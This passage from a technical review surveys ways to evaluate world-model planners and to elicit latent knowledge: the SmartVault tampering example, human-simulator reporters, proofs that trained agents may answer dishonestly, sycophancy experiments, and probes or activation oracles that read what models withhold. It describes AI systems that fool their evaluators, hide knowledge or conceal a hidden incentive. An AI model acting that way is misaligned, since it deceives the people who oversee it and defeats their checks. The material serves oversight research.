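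### Small reward errors and collapsed returns

A reward error can also look small because of the units. Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, compared five released versions of TD-MPC2 on a task where a simulated cheetah has to run. For each version, Vakalis had the model imagine five steps under recorded actions and encoded the real state that followed the same actions. Operator error compares the imagined and encoded states on the model's predicted reward and value and on the 16 main directions in which its latent states vary. It divides each difference by the normal spread of that quantity, so an error of 1 is as large as the typical variation between states.

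| Parameters | Total reward earned | Operator error | Raw reward-prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.3 | 0.91 | 0.042 |
| 5 million | 26.1 | 0.30 | 0.028 |
| 19 million | 91.5 | 0.28 | 0.053 |
| 48 million | 43.9 | 0.36 | 0.031 |
| 317 million | 0.9 | 2.62 | 0.091 |

The largest version earned almost nothing, although its reward error was below 0.1. Operator error had a rank correlation of −0.90 with the reward earned, compared with −0.30 for raw reward error. But when Vakalis divided the reward error by the normal spread of rewards, its correlation also became −0.90. An error of 0.091 is therefore worse than it looks, and most of operator error's advantage over raw reward error came from the scaling.

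The evidence is also limited. It comes from only five versions of one training recipe, and even the best earned only 91.5 on this task, while the largest version earned about 800 to 930 on two related tasks. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports the reverse mismatch, in which TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 can earn high rewards even though their latent predictions are inaccurate after only a few steps. The paper suggests that the policy and value networks may compensate for the predictor's errors.

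A planner compares actions from the same starting point, so it needs a model that correctly predicts how their results differ. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested this in three stages. The first checks whether a probe can read a task variable, here the cheetah's speed, from encoded states. The second checks whether the probe can detect the real effect of a changed action after five steps. If both checks succeed, the third stage compares the model's imagined effect with the real one.

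Three LeWorldModel checkpoints passed the two preliminary checks. The probe's R² was about 0.6 for current speed and between 0.13 and 0.20 for the real effects of actions. For the imagined effects, it was between −6.33 and −3.36. A negative R² is worse than predicting that the action makes no difference. The overall change in the latent state was close to correct, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change. But the part of the change that mattered for speed was nearly at right angles to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Averaging the error over the whole latent state would have hidden this error.

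The result doesn't hold for every model. Five versions of another predictor, PreJEPA, underestimated the effects instead, with R² values near zero. On a second task, spinning an object with a finger, one of three LeWorldModel runs had an R² below zero and the other two scored 0.29 and 0.37. In all of these runs, the imagined outcome was less accurate than the probe's reading of the real one. The preliminary check on the cheetah was also weak, since the probe explained at most a fifth of the real effects. Vakalis does not claim that these errors reduce the reward an agent earns.

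The audit paper repeats the TD-MPC2 comparison and describes the largest version's reward error as among the best of the five, but the table in the earlier paper shows it was the worst.

### Training the evaluator on imagined states

Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, used a small video game to study how to score predicted states that could never occur. In the game, a ship fires bullets at three targets. The player loses 1 point per shot, and gains 20 for hitting the centre of a target or 10 for hitting any other part. The world model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous screen. If the patch is too small to include the bullet below the target, the model predicts a malformed explosion that never appears in the real game.

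A reward function written from the game's rules would give the malformed picture 0, because it contains no proper explosion. This function is perfect on every real screen, but here it would score a successful shot as a miss. For planning, the malformed picture should score 20, because the real game would have registered a hit. The evaluator can't learn this from more recordings of real screens, because the picture never appears in them.

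Talvitie's solution is to run the same actions in the model and in the real environment, then train the reward model to give each imagined state the reward that the environment gave at that step. The paper's name for the remaining error is the hallucinated reward error. With s for the real state, z for the imagined one and T for the number of steps, it is

Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · E|R(s, a) − R̂(z, a)|, for t = 1 to T

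Talvitie proves that this sum limits the error in the model's estimate of total reward. This limit is never larger than the corresponding standard one, which adds the reward error on real states to a penalty for every wrong imagined state. A wrong imagined state adds nothing to Talvitie's sum if its score is right.

In the version of the game with patches that were too small, Talvitie first trained the predictor to stay stable when it worked from its own outputs. Planning still failed with the "perfect" reward function, and it did poorly with a reward model trained on real screens. When the reward model was trained on imagined screens, planning performed almost as well as it did with a perfect model. The proofs assume an environment without randomness and imagined actions that don't depend on the state. All the experiments used variants of one game.

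MuZero and TD-MPC2 already train their reward heads on predicted states, and Singh's second network used a similar idea. Training on predicted states has two further drawbacks. It ties the evaluator to one predictor's mistakes, so a new predictor needs a new evaluator. It also works only if those mistakes are consistent. If the same malformed picture followed both hits and misses, no score could be right for both. When a model is poor enough, it may be safer not to optimise in it at all. Tharwat and colleagues gave this reason for not training a success classifier on their second world model.

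### Repairs that use human preferences

Talvitie's method needs the real environment to supply the correct rewards. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes that people compare pairs of imagined events instead. In the paper's example, one imagined route through a maze reaches the goal in three steps by cutting through a wall, and another takes seven steps along the corridors. Someone asked which route does the task better may choose the short one, and a reward model trained on that answer would reinforce the error. *RENEW* therefore asks people which route is more physically realistic and uses their answer to correct the predictor.

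The training rule uses the predictor's own probabilities to predict which of two outcomes a person will find more realistic. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.6 to a cup passing through a kettle and 0.2 to the cup stopping against it. For a single step, the rule predicts that the person will choose the cup stopping with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. When the person does choose it, training raises this figure by making the predictor treat stopping as more likely relative to passing through.

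With random comparisons, the method needed about a million answers to reach an error comparable to that from training on 1,000 real transitions. RENEW therefore selects comparisons where several copies of the predictor disagree. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% for random selection. In 20-by-20 mazes, the share rose from 87.9% to 94.9%.

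The copies can all be wrong in the same way, and RENEW would then generate few questions where they are most needed. The drift that Berger and colleagues found is less of a threat, because RENEW compares single steps from valid starting states rather than long imagined sequences. A larger gap in the evidence is that every answer came from a program that knew the correct transitions, not from people. The maze experiments also measured prediction accuracy, not whether a planner stopped exploiting the model. Human judges would have to see the imagined events, but LeWorldModel has no decoder to draw them.

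## What if the evaluator sees only the model's outputs?

A person who scores decoded pictures sees only what a camera would record, so a plan that tampers with the camera can look fine even if the prediction is accurate. The world model's latent state may contain information about the tampering that the pictures don't show. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report such information.

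### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and so many actuators that nobody knows how to combine them into a good defence. A predictor takes the recent video and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. People rate some of these predicted videos, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the planner searches for the actions with the highest predicted rating.

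Suppose one sequence of actions lets a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows a diamond on its pedestal. The predicted video shows the diamond in place, so the evaluator gives the plan the top rating. As with the painted wall in the corridor, the observation is misleading, but here the planner's own search found the actions that produce it. The evaluator makes this mistake even though the predicted video is accurate and people are right to want the diamond kept safe.

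To predict that the camera will still show a diamond, the predictor had to take the screen into account. Its latent state therefore probably contains the information people need. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list signs of it. For example, if the predictor knows a fact, some feature of its computation should reliably track that fact and improve its predictions. They consider only plain questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

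More cameras would stop simple tampering, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because a stronger planner might fool every sensor at once, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. Instead, they propose a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's latent state and answers questions. If it answers that the diamond will be gone, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

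### Two reporters with the same training score

People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a weak AI run the vault during training, so that people can follow everything that happens, including crude attempts at tampering. At least two very different reporters would then answer every training question correctly.

The direct translator applies a translation map τ to the latent state z and answers τ(z). For example, the predictor might store what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the point that holds the diamond and works out which of these descriptions fits.

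The human simulator decodes the predicted video, g(z), and then computes what a person would conclude from it, h(g(z)). Both τ(z) and h(g(z)) are functions of the latent state, so a network that reads z could learn either. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond in the room?"

| Case | Used in training? | Predicted video | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
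| Quiet night | Yes | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft | Yes | Thief takes diamond | No | No | No |
| Theft behind a crude photograph | Yes | Photograph with visible edges | No | No | No |
| Theft behind a perfect screen | No | Diamond on pedestal | No | No | Yes |

In the first three cases, both reporters match the labels, so their training error is zero. They give different answers only in the last case, but people who watched the video would wrongly label it "yes", so they can't add it to the training data with the right label. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If 1,000 training cases include three in which someone missed a fake diamond, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches 997.

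Christiano and colleagues think training might well produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. But they want a method that works in the worst case, because if a method fails once AI systems are much more capable, people may have little time to fix it. They therefore treat the research as a game between two players. One proposes a training method, and the other offers a counterexample, which can be any possible predictor, even an unlikely one, for which the method would produce a bad reporter.

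### Better labels

The first remedy is to use labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. A viewer who checks only three others will miss it. A reporter that imitates the viewer would then give a wrong answer in training, while the direct translator would give the right one.

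The counterexample is a reporter that reasons with human concepts, but better than any viewer. It checks all hundred weaknesses and finds the ninth. It fails only when an attack depends on something no human understands, such as an unknown physical effect that corrupts the camera's memory, so no human operator could have put such an attack in the training data.

AI assistants could teach people new concepts, which would let them label more cases. But training a predictor to gain knowledge may take far fewer resources than producing explanations that people can follow. If resources are limited, the planner could still exploit facts that nobody has had time to learn.

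### Penalties on the reporter

Another approach keeps the same labels but changes what training favours, for example by minimising the reporter's error plus a penalty for complexity. If two reporters have the same error, training then favours the simpler one. This seems to favour the direct translator, which needs only a dictionary, over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the vault.

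However, the simulator's complexity depends only on how people reason, while the dictionary can grow with the predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. A predictor that represents solid bodies needs a short dictionary, one that represents molecules needs a longer one, and one that represents physical fields needs a longer one still. At some point the simulator becomes simpler than the dictionary. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't realistic, but they think translation may already be complex for existing networks.

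Penalising computation time looks more promising. The direct translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, while the human simulator has to redo the human's reasoning from the video. The penalty still favours the simulator if that reasoning takes little computation in every training case. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some set of training questions would be hard enough to favour the translator, and they left this as an open problem.

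### Rewarding answers that depend on the latent state

The three researchers wrote their report at the Alignment Research Center, which then ran a contest for further ideas. Its *ELK prize results* covers the main types among 197 proposals. Several contestants started from pairs of situations with the same predicted video, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator has to give the same answer for both situations, but the direct translator can give different ones. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's latent state.

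A reporter can satisfy this rule by using the latent state as a random seed, a source of arbitrary numbers. Suppose 100 latent states all produce the same reassuring video, the diamond is gone in five of them, and a person who saw the video would put the chance of theft at 5%. The reporter uses irrelevant digits of the latent state to pick five of the 100 states, and answers "gone" for those. Its answers now vary as much as the translator's and match the person's 5% estimate, but on average it catches only one theft in twenty.

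A stronger version rewards answers that help a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal activity. Arbitrary answers are hard to use this way, but the reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Some contestants tried to prevent this by removing variation in wording and requiring the answers to be consistent. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to these versions because defeating them requires the further assumption that the reporter can, with little computation, encode information in its choice among the possible worlds that fit the video.

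Another prize-winning idea is to train with a penalty for answers that jump between nearby latent states. For example, a thief might raise the screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until the tenth attempt is so fast that it falls between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe", which the penalty would discourage. However, nearby latent states needn't describe similar situations. If the predictor stores information as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the latent state but reverses its meaning, so the penalty could fall on the direct translator instead.

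All these counterexamples are thought experiments. Most also depend on the human simulator being simpler or faster than the direct translator, which neither document measures in a trained network. They are useful mainly for identifying what each remedy has to assume. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

### Two impossibility theorems

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) replace this case-by-case game with general proofs in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They assume that the agent and its trainers describe the world with the same variables, so the difficulty comes only from what the evaluator can observe, not from translating between ontologies.

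Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather using a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind. Someone asks whether the sun was shining, which the report doesn't record. Let Y be the truth about the sunshine and D the AI's answer. An evaluator who sees only the same report forms a judgement E, and the AI's reward is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. The reward can't depend directly on Y because the evaluator never observes it.

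Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthful answers, which are correct, from honest ones, which give the value that is most probable under the agent's own model. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report is honest but not truthful. Honest and truthful answers are the same when the agent is sufficiently capable and has enough information to settle the question. This definition of honesty may be too weak for a planner, because "the diamond is in the room" is the honest answer whether its probability is 51% or 99%.

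The proofs need a little notation. Let x be everything the agent sees, including the question, and define

- y* = the value y with the highest P(Y = y | x), the best guess about the truth
- y_E = the value y with the highest P(E = y | x), the best guess about the evaluator's judgement

Let S be the set of conditions available for training, such as the climates that the weather reports come from. An agent is robustly capable on S if it earns the highest possible expected reward in every condition in S.

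**If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest.** A learnable mistake is a case in which y_E differs from y*. The expected reward for an answer d is P(E = d | x), which is highest when d = y_E, so a capable agent gives that answer. Friedl and colleagues use an earlier theorem that sufficiently capable agents have accurate models of their environment, so the agent's own best guess is y*, but it answers y_E. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator, because the judge it imitates need not be human.

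Suppose the sun shines on 80% of cold, dry days, but the evaluator associates sunshine with warmth and always judges "no sun" on those days. Then "sun" earns 0 and "no sun" earns 1, so training rewards the dishonest answer. If the evaluator instead judges "sun" on those days but makes a random mistake on one day in ten, "sun" earns 0.9 on average and "no sun" earns 0.1. The honest answer still earns more because the agent can't predict the mistakes.

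The full proof covers the conditions used in training. The earlier theorem also requires that the agent's answer affect nothing except its own reward, so the result doesn't directly cover a reporter whose answers decide which plan the vault carries out.

**If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, an indifferent training strategy may still produce the evaluation simulator.** A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either one. The proof compares a goal that rewards the agent when D = y* with one that rewards it when D = E.

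1. In every training condition, y* = y_E, so the same answers are best for both goals.
2. Take an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly in all conditions. On S it also does as well as possible on the first goal, so it is robustly capable there.
3. An indifferent strategy may therefore produce this agent.
4. In some condition outside S, y_E differs from y*. The agent answers y_E there, which is dishonest.

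In the weather reporter example, suppose every training report comes from a region where dry days are always sunny, so an evaluator that judges by rainfall alone gives perfect feedback. Later the agent receives reports from a region where many dry days are overcast, and an unusually low temperature reveals which ones. An honest agent answers "no sun" on those days, while the evaluation simulator still answers "sun".

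### What the theorems leave open

The second theorem proves that a bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. It also relies heavily on the assumption that the training strategy is "indifferent", meaning that it might produce any agent that does perfectly in training. The proof then only has to show that one of those agents is dishonest. The abstract states more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee honesty. But a strategy can score only behaviour and still favour one kind of agent, because networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions first. Since the definition of "indifferent" depends on what the developers know, the theorem still applies unless they can establish that this tendency favours honesty.

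Penalties on complexity or computation time are meant to make training favour the honest agent. Developers could also use the agent's internals, for example by rewarding answers that agree with what a probe reads from its latent states. Friedl and colleagues list such feedback as future work. The second theorem also wouldn't apply if the evaluator were reliable in every condition the agent might meet, but a planner that searches for high scores tends to find the conditions in which the evaluator fails.

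The assumption of shared variables makes the negative result stronger in one way, because even a perfect dictionary between the two ontologies wouldn't make training select the honest agent. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* gives conditions under which a correct τ exists, but a network with access to it can still learn h(g(z)).

### Telling the model who is judging

Training could also change which evaluator the model simulates. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any used in training. For the vault, the training descriptions might specify a judge who saw footage from one camera or five, and the prompt used after training might specify a judge who knows where the diamond is.

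They tested the method on language models rather than planners. In the first experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political texts with four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labelled each with its slant. None of the texts was unbiased. They then asked for answers under the label "unbiased" and checked whether the model treated opposing views even-handedly. It did so on 64.8% of paired prompts, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels.

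Before any of this training, the model scored 82.0%, although it refused requests more often. The labels therefore restored a little under half of the even-handedness that the biased texts had removed. Harris and colleagues also warn that an AI model did the grading and that a closely related model wrote the training texts.

The second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether someone's answer to a one-digit addition was right. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while approving it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points. A label indicated to the model how suggestible the evaluator was. In the test, the label was 0%, lower than any label used in training. Approvals of wrong answers fell from 47.9% without labels to 21.6% with them. These percentages are apparently shares of all problems, about half of which contained a wrong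 answer. Results varied greatly between runs, and the model remained sycophantic in three of the nine.

The reward rule limits what we can conclude from this second result. Correcting a wrong answer earns more reward than approving it whenever s is below 1, which was the case for half of the training range. The model had already been rewarded for honest corrections under the stricter labels, so it only had to continue making them under the 0% label. Without labels, s averaged 1, so correcting and approving earned the same reward on average, and training put little pressure on the model to change. The political experiment is a better test of generalising to a new standard, because no training text met that standard.

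The Alignment Research Center described a counterexample to a similar idea in 2022. Suppose we number evaluators by quality and label each training answer with its evaluator's number. The model can learn to predict an evaluator's judgement from its number. If we ask for the judgement of an evaluator numbered far above any in training, the model may respond badly, because it has learned how the labelled data arise, and no evaluator of that quality produced any of that data.

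Harris and colleagues discuss nearly the same objection. They argue that a model will probably take the description at least partly at face value, because it contains information about how the model's answer will be judged, but they are uncertain and call for more work. They also argue that it is easier to describe feedback accurately than to give accurate feedback. Their experiments don't settle the question for the vault, because people can check a sum or recognise a one-sided article, but nobody watching the video can see the theft.

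### Interpretations that only make the answers true

Even if we could guarantee that the reporter is a translator, which never models the human judge and answers only by mapping words to the predictor's states, it would still need to learn the right mapping. Training treats the human answers as a set of sentences and looks for a mapping that makes them true, and logic puts few limits on such mappings. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties, has some interpretation that makes all of them true. A large predictor has many internal states from which a reporter could build such an interpretation.

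In the vault, the word "diamond" could map to the predictor's variable for the diamond or to its variable for the bright shape in the middle of the camera's picture. If the shape appears in the training cases exactly when the diamond is in the room, both mappings give the same answers in training about whether the diamond is there. When a thief puts up the perfect screen and takes the diamond, the shape stays in the picture. A reporter with the second mapping still answers "yes", which is a faithful translation of the predictor's state under that mapping.

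More varied training cases would rule out many accidental mappings, and a complexity penalty would rule out others. The crude photograph in the earlier table might already rule out a mapping to any bright shape, but not a mapping to "a shape that a person would take for a diamond". Human mistakes favour that mapping, just as they favour the human simulator. In the predictor, the variable for the real diamond changes when the thief lifts it, while the variable for the apparent diamond changes when the screen lights up. An evaluator that sees only the answers cannot detect this difference.

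## Can an evaluator learn to read the planner's internal states?

The planner's latent states could show whether a reporter tracks the real diamond or only its appearance on camera, if someone can work out what those states mean. A reader is any function that maps another system's latent states to something the evaluator can use, such as a score or a sentence. Probes and translation maps are readers.

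Researchers test readers in several ways. The simplest measure is decoding accuracy, the share of new states that the reader gets right. High accuracy can mislead, because a human simulator also gets the easy cases right. In a transfer test, researchers therefore train the reader on cases that people can label, then use withheld correct answers to score it on cases that people couldn't have judged. In a causal test, they change the latent state along the direction that the reader associates with a property and check whether the system's behaviour changes to match. If it doesn't, the system may store the property without using it.

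### Matching messages by the beliefs they cause

Before training a reader, we need to define a correct translation. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) proposed a definition in *Translating Neuralese* for agents that cooperate by sending each other vectors. In one of their games, two cars that can't see each other have to cross an intersection, and they avoid a crash by exchanging lists of numbers. Nobody speaks both this language and a human one, and a person in the same position might choose to say something different. Andreas and colleagues therefore treat two messages as equivalent if they give a listener the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

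Let x be the speaker's situation and c what the listener already sees. By Bayes' rule, a listener who receives message z gives each situation the probability

β(x) = P(x | z, c) = P(z | x) · P(x, c) / Σ P(z | x′) · P(x′, c)

where the sum covers every possible situation x′. The quality of a translation from z to z′ is

q(z, z′) = E[D(β for z ‖ β for z′)]

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that de Blanc used, and E averages over the situations in which both messages are likely. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest q.

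Suppose a cup is equally likely to be in the sink, on the counter or on the floor, and a planner produces the code z only when it is on the floor. People say "it fell" in 90% of the floor cases and in the 10% of counter cases where the cup has tipped over. They say "it missed the sink" equally often for the counter and the floor. A listener who hears "it fell" assigns the floor a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, so the divergence is ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11. For "it missed the sink", the probability is 0.5 and the divergence is ln(1/0.5) ≈ 0.69, so "it fell" is the better translation of z.

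Andreas and colleagues also prove a bound for a simple game with rewards between 0 and 1. If the divergence is at most D, a listener who acts rationally on the translation earns an expected reward at most √(2D) lower than a listener who understands the original message. The bound is about 0.46 for "it fell" and 1.18 for "it missed the sink". The second bound is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 1.

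They considered matching messages by the actions the messages cause instead, but rejected this because it can produce false translations. In their example, one language has a word for each of three shapes, while another has only "few" and "many" for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever that matches the shape's size. "Hexagon" should become "many", but because of the sizes in this game, only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the right lever. A reader trained only to make the evaluator's decisions turn out well could likewise learn translations that are useful but false.

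Matching beliefs also has a weakness, which can be shown with a calculation for the vault example that is not in the paper. Suppose people who see only the video say "safe" on 95 quiet nights and on five nights when a thief hides behind the perfect screen. The predictor has a code that occurs only on those five nights. A listener who hears "safe" gives the hidden theft a probability of 0.05, so the divergence is ln 20 ≈ 3.0. Nobody says "stolen" on those five nights, so the divergence for that word is infinite. The method would therefore translate the code for a hidden theft as "safe", because people say "safe" when one happens.

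### The search for a truth direction

In most later work, researchers look for truth directly in the activations of language models, which are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. These activations serve as the network's latent state.

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without any labels. The method takes a question such as "Is this claim true?" and makes two versions, one that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the two versions differ by more than the added word. The probe turns each version's activation into a probability, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimises

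(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

The formula isn't specific to truth, so any other feature that flips between the two versions can satisfy it. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that CCS can instead learn whether a character in the prompt agrees with the claim.

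Other researchers built tests in which the experimenters know the right answer but the model's output doesn't give it. Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to answer wrongly only in marked contexts, and still read the correct answers from the activations. *MechELK* (2026) uses these models as a benchmark. Fabien Roger and colleagues released datasets in 2023 that resemble the vault more closely. Each example includes several measurements of whether something happened, and a detector has to distinguish real events from tampering with the measurements. Their detectors beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

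Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual benchmarks make such methods look better than they are. They tested CCS, other methods without labels, and probes trained on an easy labelled task, comparing the sizes of numbers. Their datasets had three complications:

- **A conspicuous distraction**: in pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one solution chosen at random had extra punctuation, a different tense or the approval of a character in the prompt.
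- **Unbalanced examples**: in one training set of computer commands, 99% were safe, and in another all of them were. An evaluator that looks for rare attacks would face similar data.
- **Questions without an answer**: the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, about which a good reader should be unsure.

No method did reliably well on any of the three, and combining them helped only partly. On a set of political statements, most methods detected the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Canavan and colleagues also helped the label-free probes by using the correct answers to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true".

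*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives a more hopeful result. Its method searches for a set of logically consistent labels that the model can easily predict from one another, without reading activations. On a task where five human annotators were right 60% of the time, it reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels, so it worked beyond what the annotators could reliably judge. But the method failed when the researchers defined a good poem as one that contains the word "sun", since nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that rule. A search without labels finds concepts that are already prominent in the model, and the evaluator's goal may not be among them.

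### Reading an answer that a model withholds

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, borrowed a method from criminal investigation. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the true one. Dingeto gives a language model a multiple-choice question and records the activation x at the end of each option. For questions that the model answers correctly, the recognition direction is

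w = average of (x for the correct option − mean x for the wrong options)

For a new question, the reader multiplies each option's activation by w, adds up the products and picks the option with the highest total.

Dingeto told eight models from five families to answer wrongly. A probe reading their internal states found the correct option with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions the models couldn't answer and 0.25 for guessing. A different probe scored 0.985, but only because it detected which answer the model was about to give. When Dingeto separated the model's output from the correct answer, that probe did no better than chance.

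The causal test added the recognition direction, w, to the activations of a wrong option. Gemma-2-9b then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Adding the direction linked to the option's letter had no effect. The recognition direction therefore influences the answer, though the model still didn't choose the altered option in most trials.

When nobody knows the correct answer, an auditor can compare the option the reader picks with the one the model gives. The table shows how well this comparison separates hidden answers from answers the model lacks, with a score of 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The password-locked model gives correct answers only after a password, and the circuit-broken model was trained to disrupt the activations behind certain answers.

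| Model | Activations | Outward behaviour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked | 0.892 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.848 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

Activations provided information that behaviour did not, but on the second model, activations alone were no better than behaviour alone. The detector also needs a copy of the model from before the modification, which the owner of a planner trained from scratch might not have.

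The main version of the reader needs questions with known correct answers, although Dingeto describes the reader as needing no collection of labelled truths. A variant without labels finds a similar direction. The multiple-choice benchmarks also had known answers, so they don't show how well the reader would do on questions that humans can't judge. A blank reading is hard to interpret. After training meant to erase knowledge, recognition fell to the level of unknown questions, but a little retraining has let other researchers recover much of the knowledge that such training targets. Optimising a model against a reader can also make the reader less reliable.

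### Putting latent states into words

A reader that chooses between given options can't report something nobody thought to list. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer open questions about another model's activations. The question contains placeholder words. At each placeholder, the software takes the oracle's own activation h and adds the vector v from the other model, scaled to the same length:

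h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classifications and predictions of nearby text. The main tests used models whose secrets came from later training and never appeared in the prompt. In one test, each model hints at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing method that reads internal states. In another, where the model follows a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best existing method 52%. The oracles had not been trained on activations from any such modified model, so these results are good evidence of transfer, even though most guesses at the secret word were wrong.

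Oracles often invent details or give answers too vague to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) explains that they can also succeed by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that text. An oracle that does this resembles the human simulator. The paper's improved training method made answers much less vague but raised overall ability only slightly, and oracles given extra training on narrow tasks never beat simple linear probes.

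Bauer and colleagues also found that results depend on how an evaluator uses the oracle's answers. On a test for flattery, one oracle said "No" so often that its accuracy was 0.50. But the probability it gave to "Yes" ranked the cases well, scoring 0.83 where guessing would score 0.5. For a secret-word task, they asked the oracle ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items passed the filter. A planner's search may well lead to cases like the ones filtered out, for which the evaluator has no trustworthy reading.

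Asking the oracle how sure it is doesn't seem to solve this. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes work in which a language model's written confidence carried almost no information about whether its answer was right, and reports the same problem in oracles. More specialised training may not help either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on the activations of a modified model can develop blind spots for particular concepts.

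*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method whose main training stage needs no correct answers. One language model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in words, and another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The trained systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

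The two models could meet this objective by developing a private code, in which the description doesn't mean what it appears to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started both models on ordinary text summaries to make this less likely. When they later paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse, so they found little sign of a private code.

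In a causal test, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a hidden instruction saying that even numbers would earn a reward, and then a user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at one point in the prompt. This made odd answers much more common. In another test, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time.

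The descriptions also make false claims about the text the model is processing at a substantial rate, and this rate didn't fall during training. General themes are more reliable than specific details, and claims that recur at neighbouring positions are more often true. An evaluator for the vault would need the less reliable specific details, such as whether a particular diamond is in the room.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, uses a more direct calculation. It measures how a small change to the activation h at layer ℓ affects the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts and many positions in each:

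J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

J·h is then rescaled and multiplied by W, the matrix the model uses to turn its last activation into scores for words. This gives a ranked list of words that the activation inclines the model to say, now or later. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" topped the list at one depth and "seven" at a greater depth.

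This method captures only 6% to 7% of the variance in a concept's representation, but the captured part largely controls what the model can report. When the researchers swapped this part for the matching part of another concept, the new concept reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the rest of the representation instead, the new concept reached the top five in 5% of trials.

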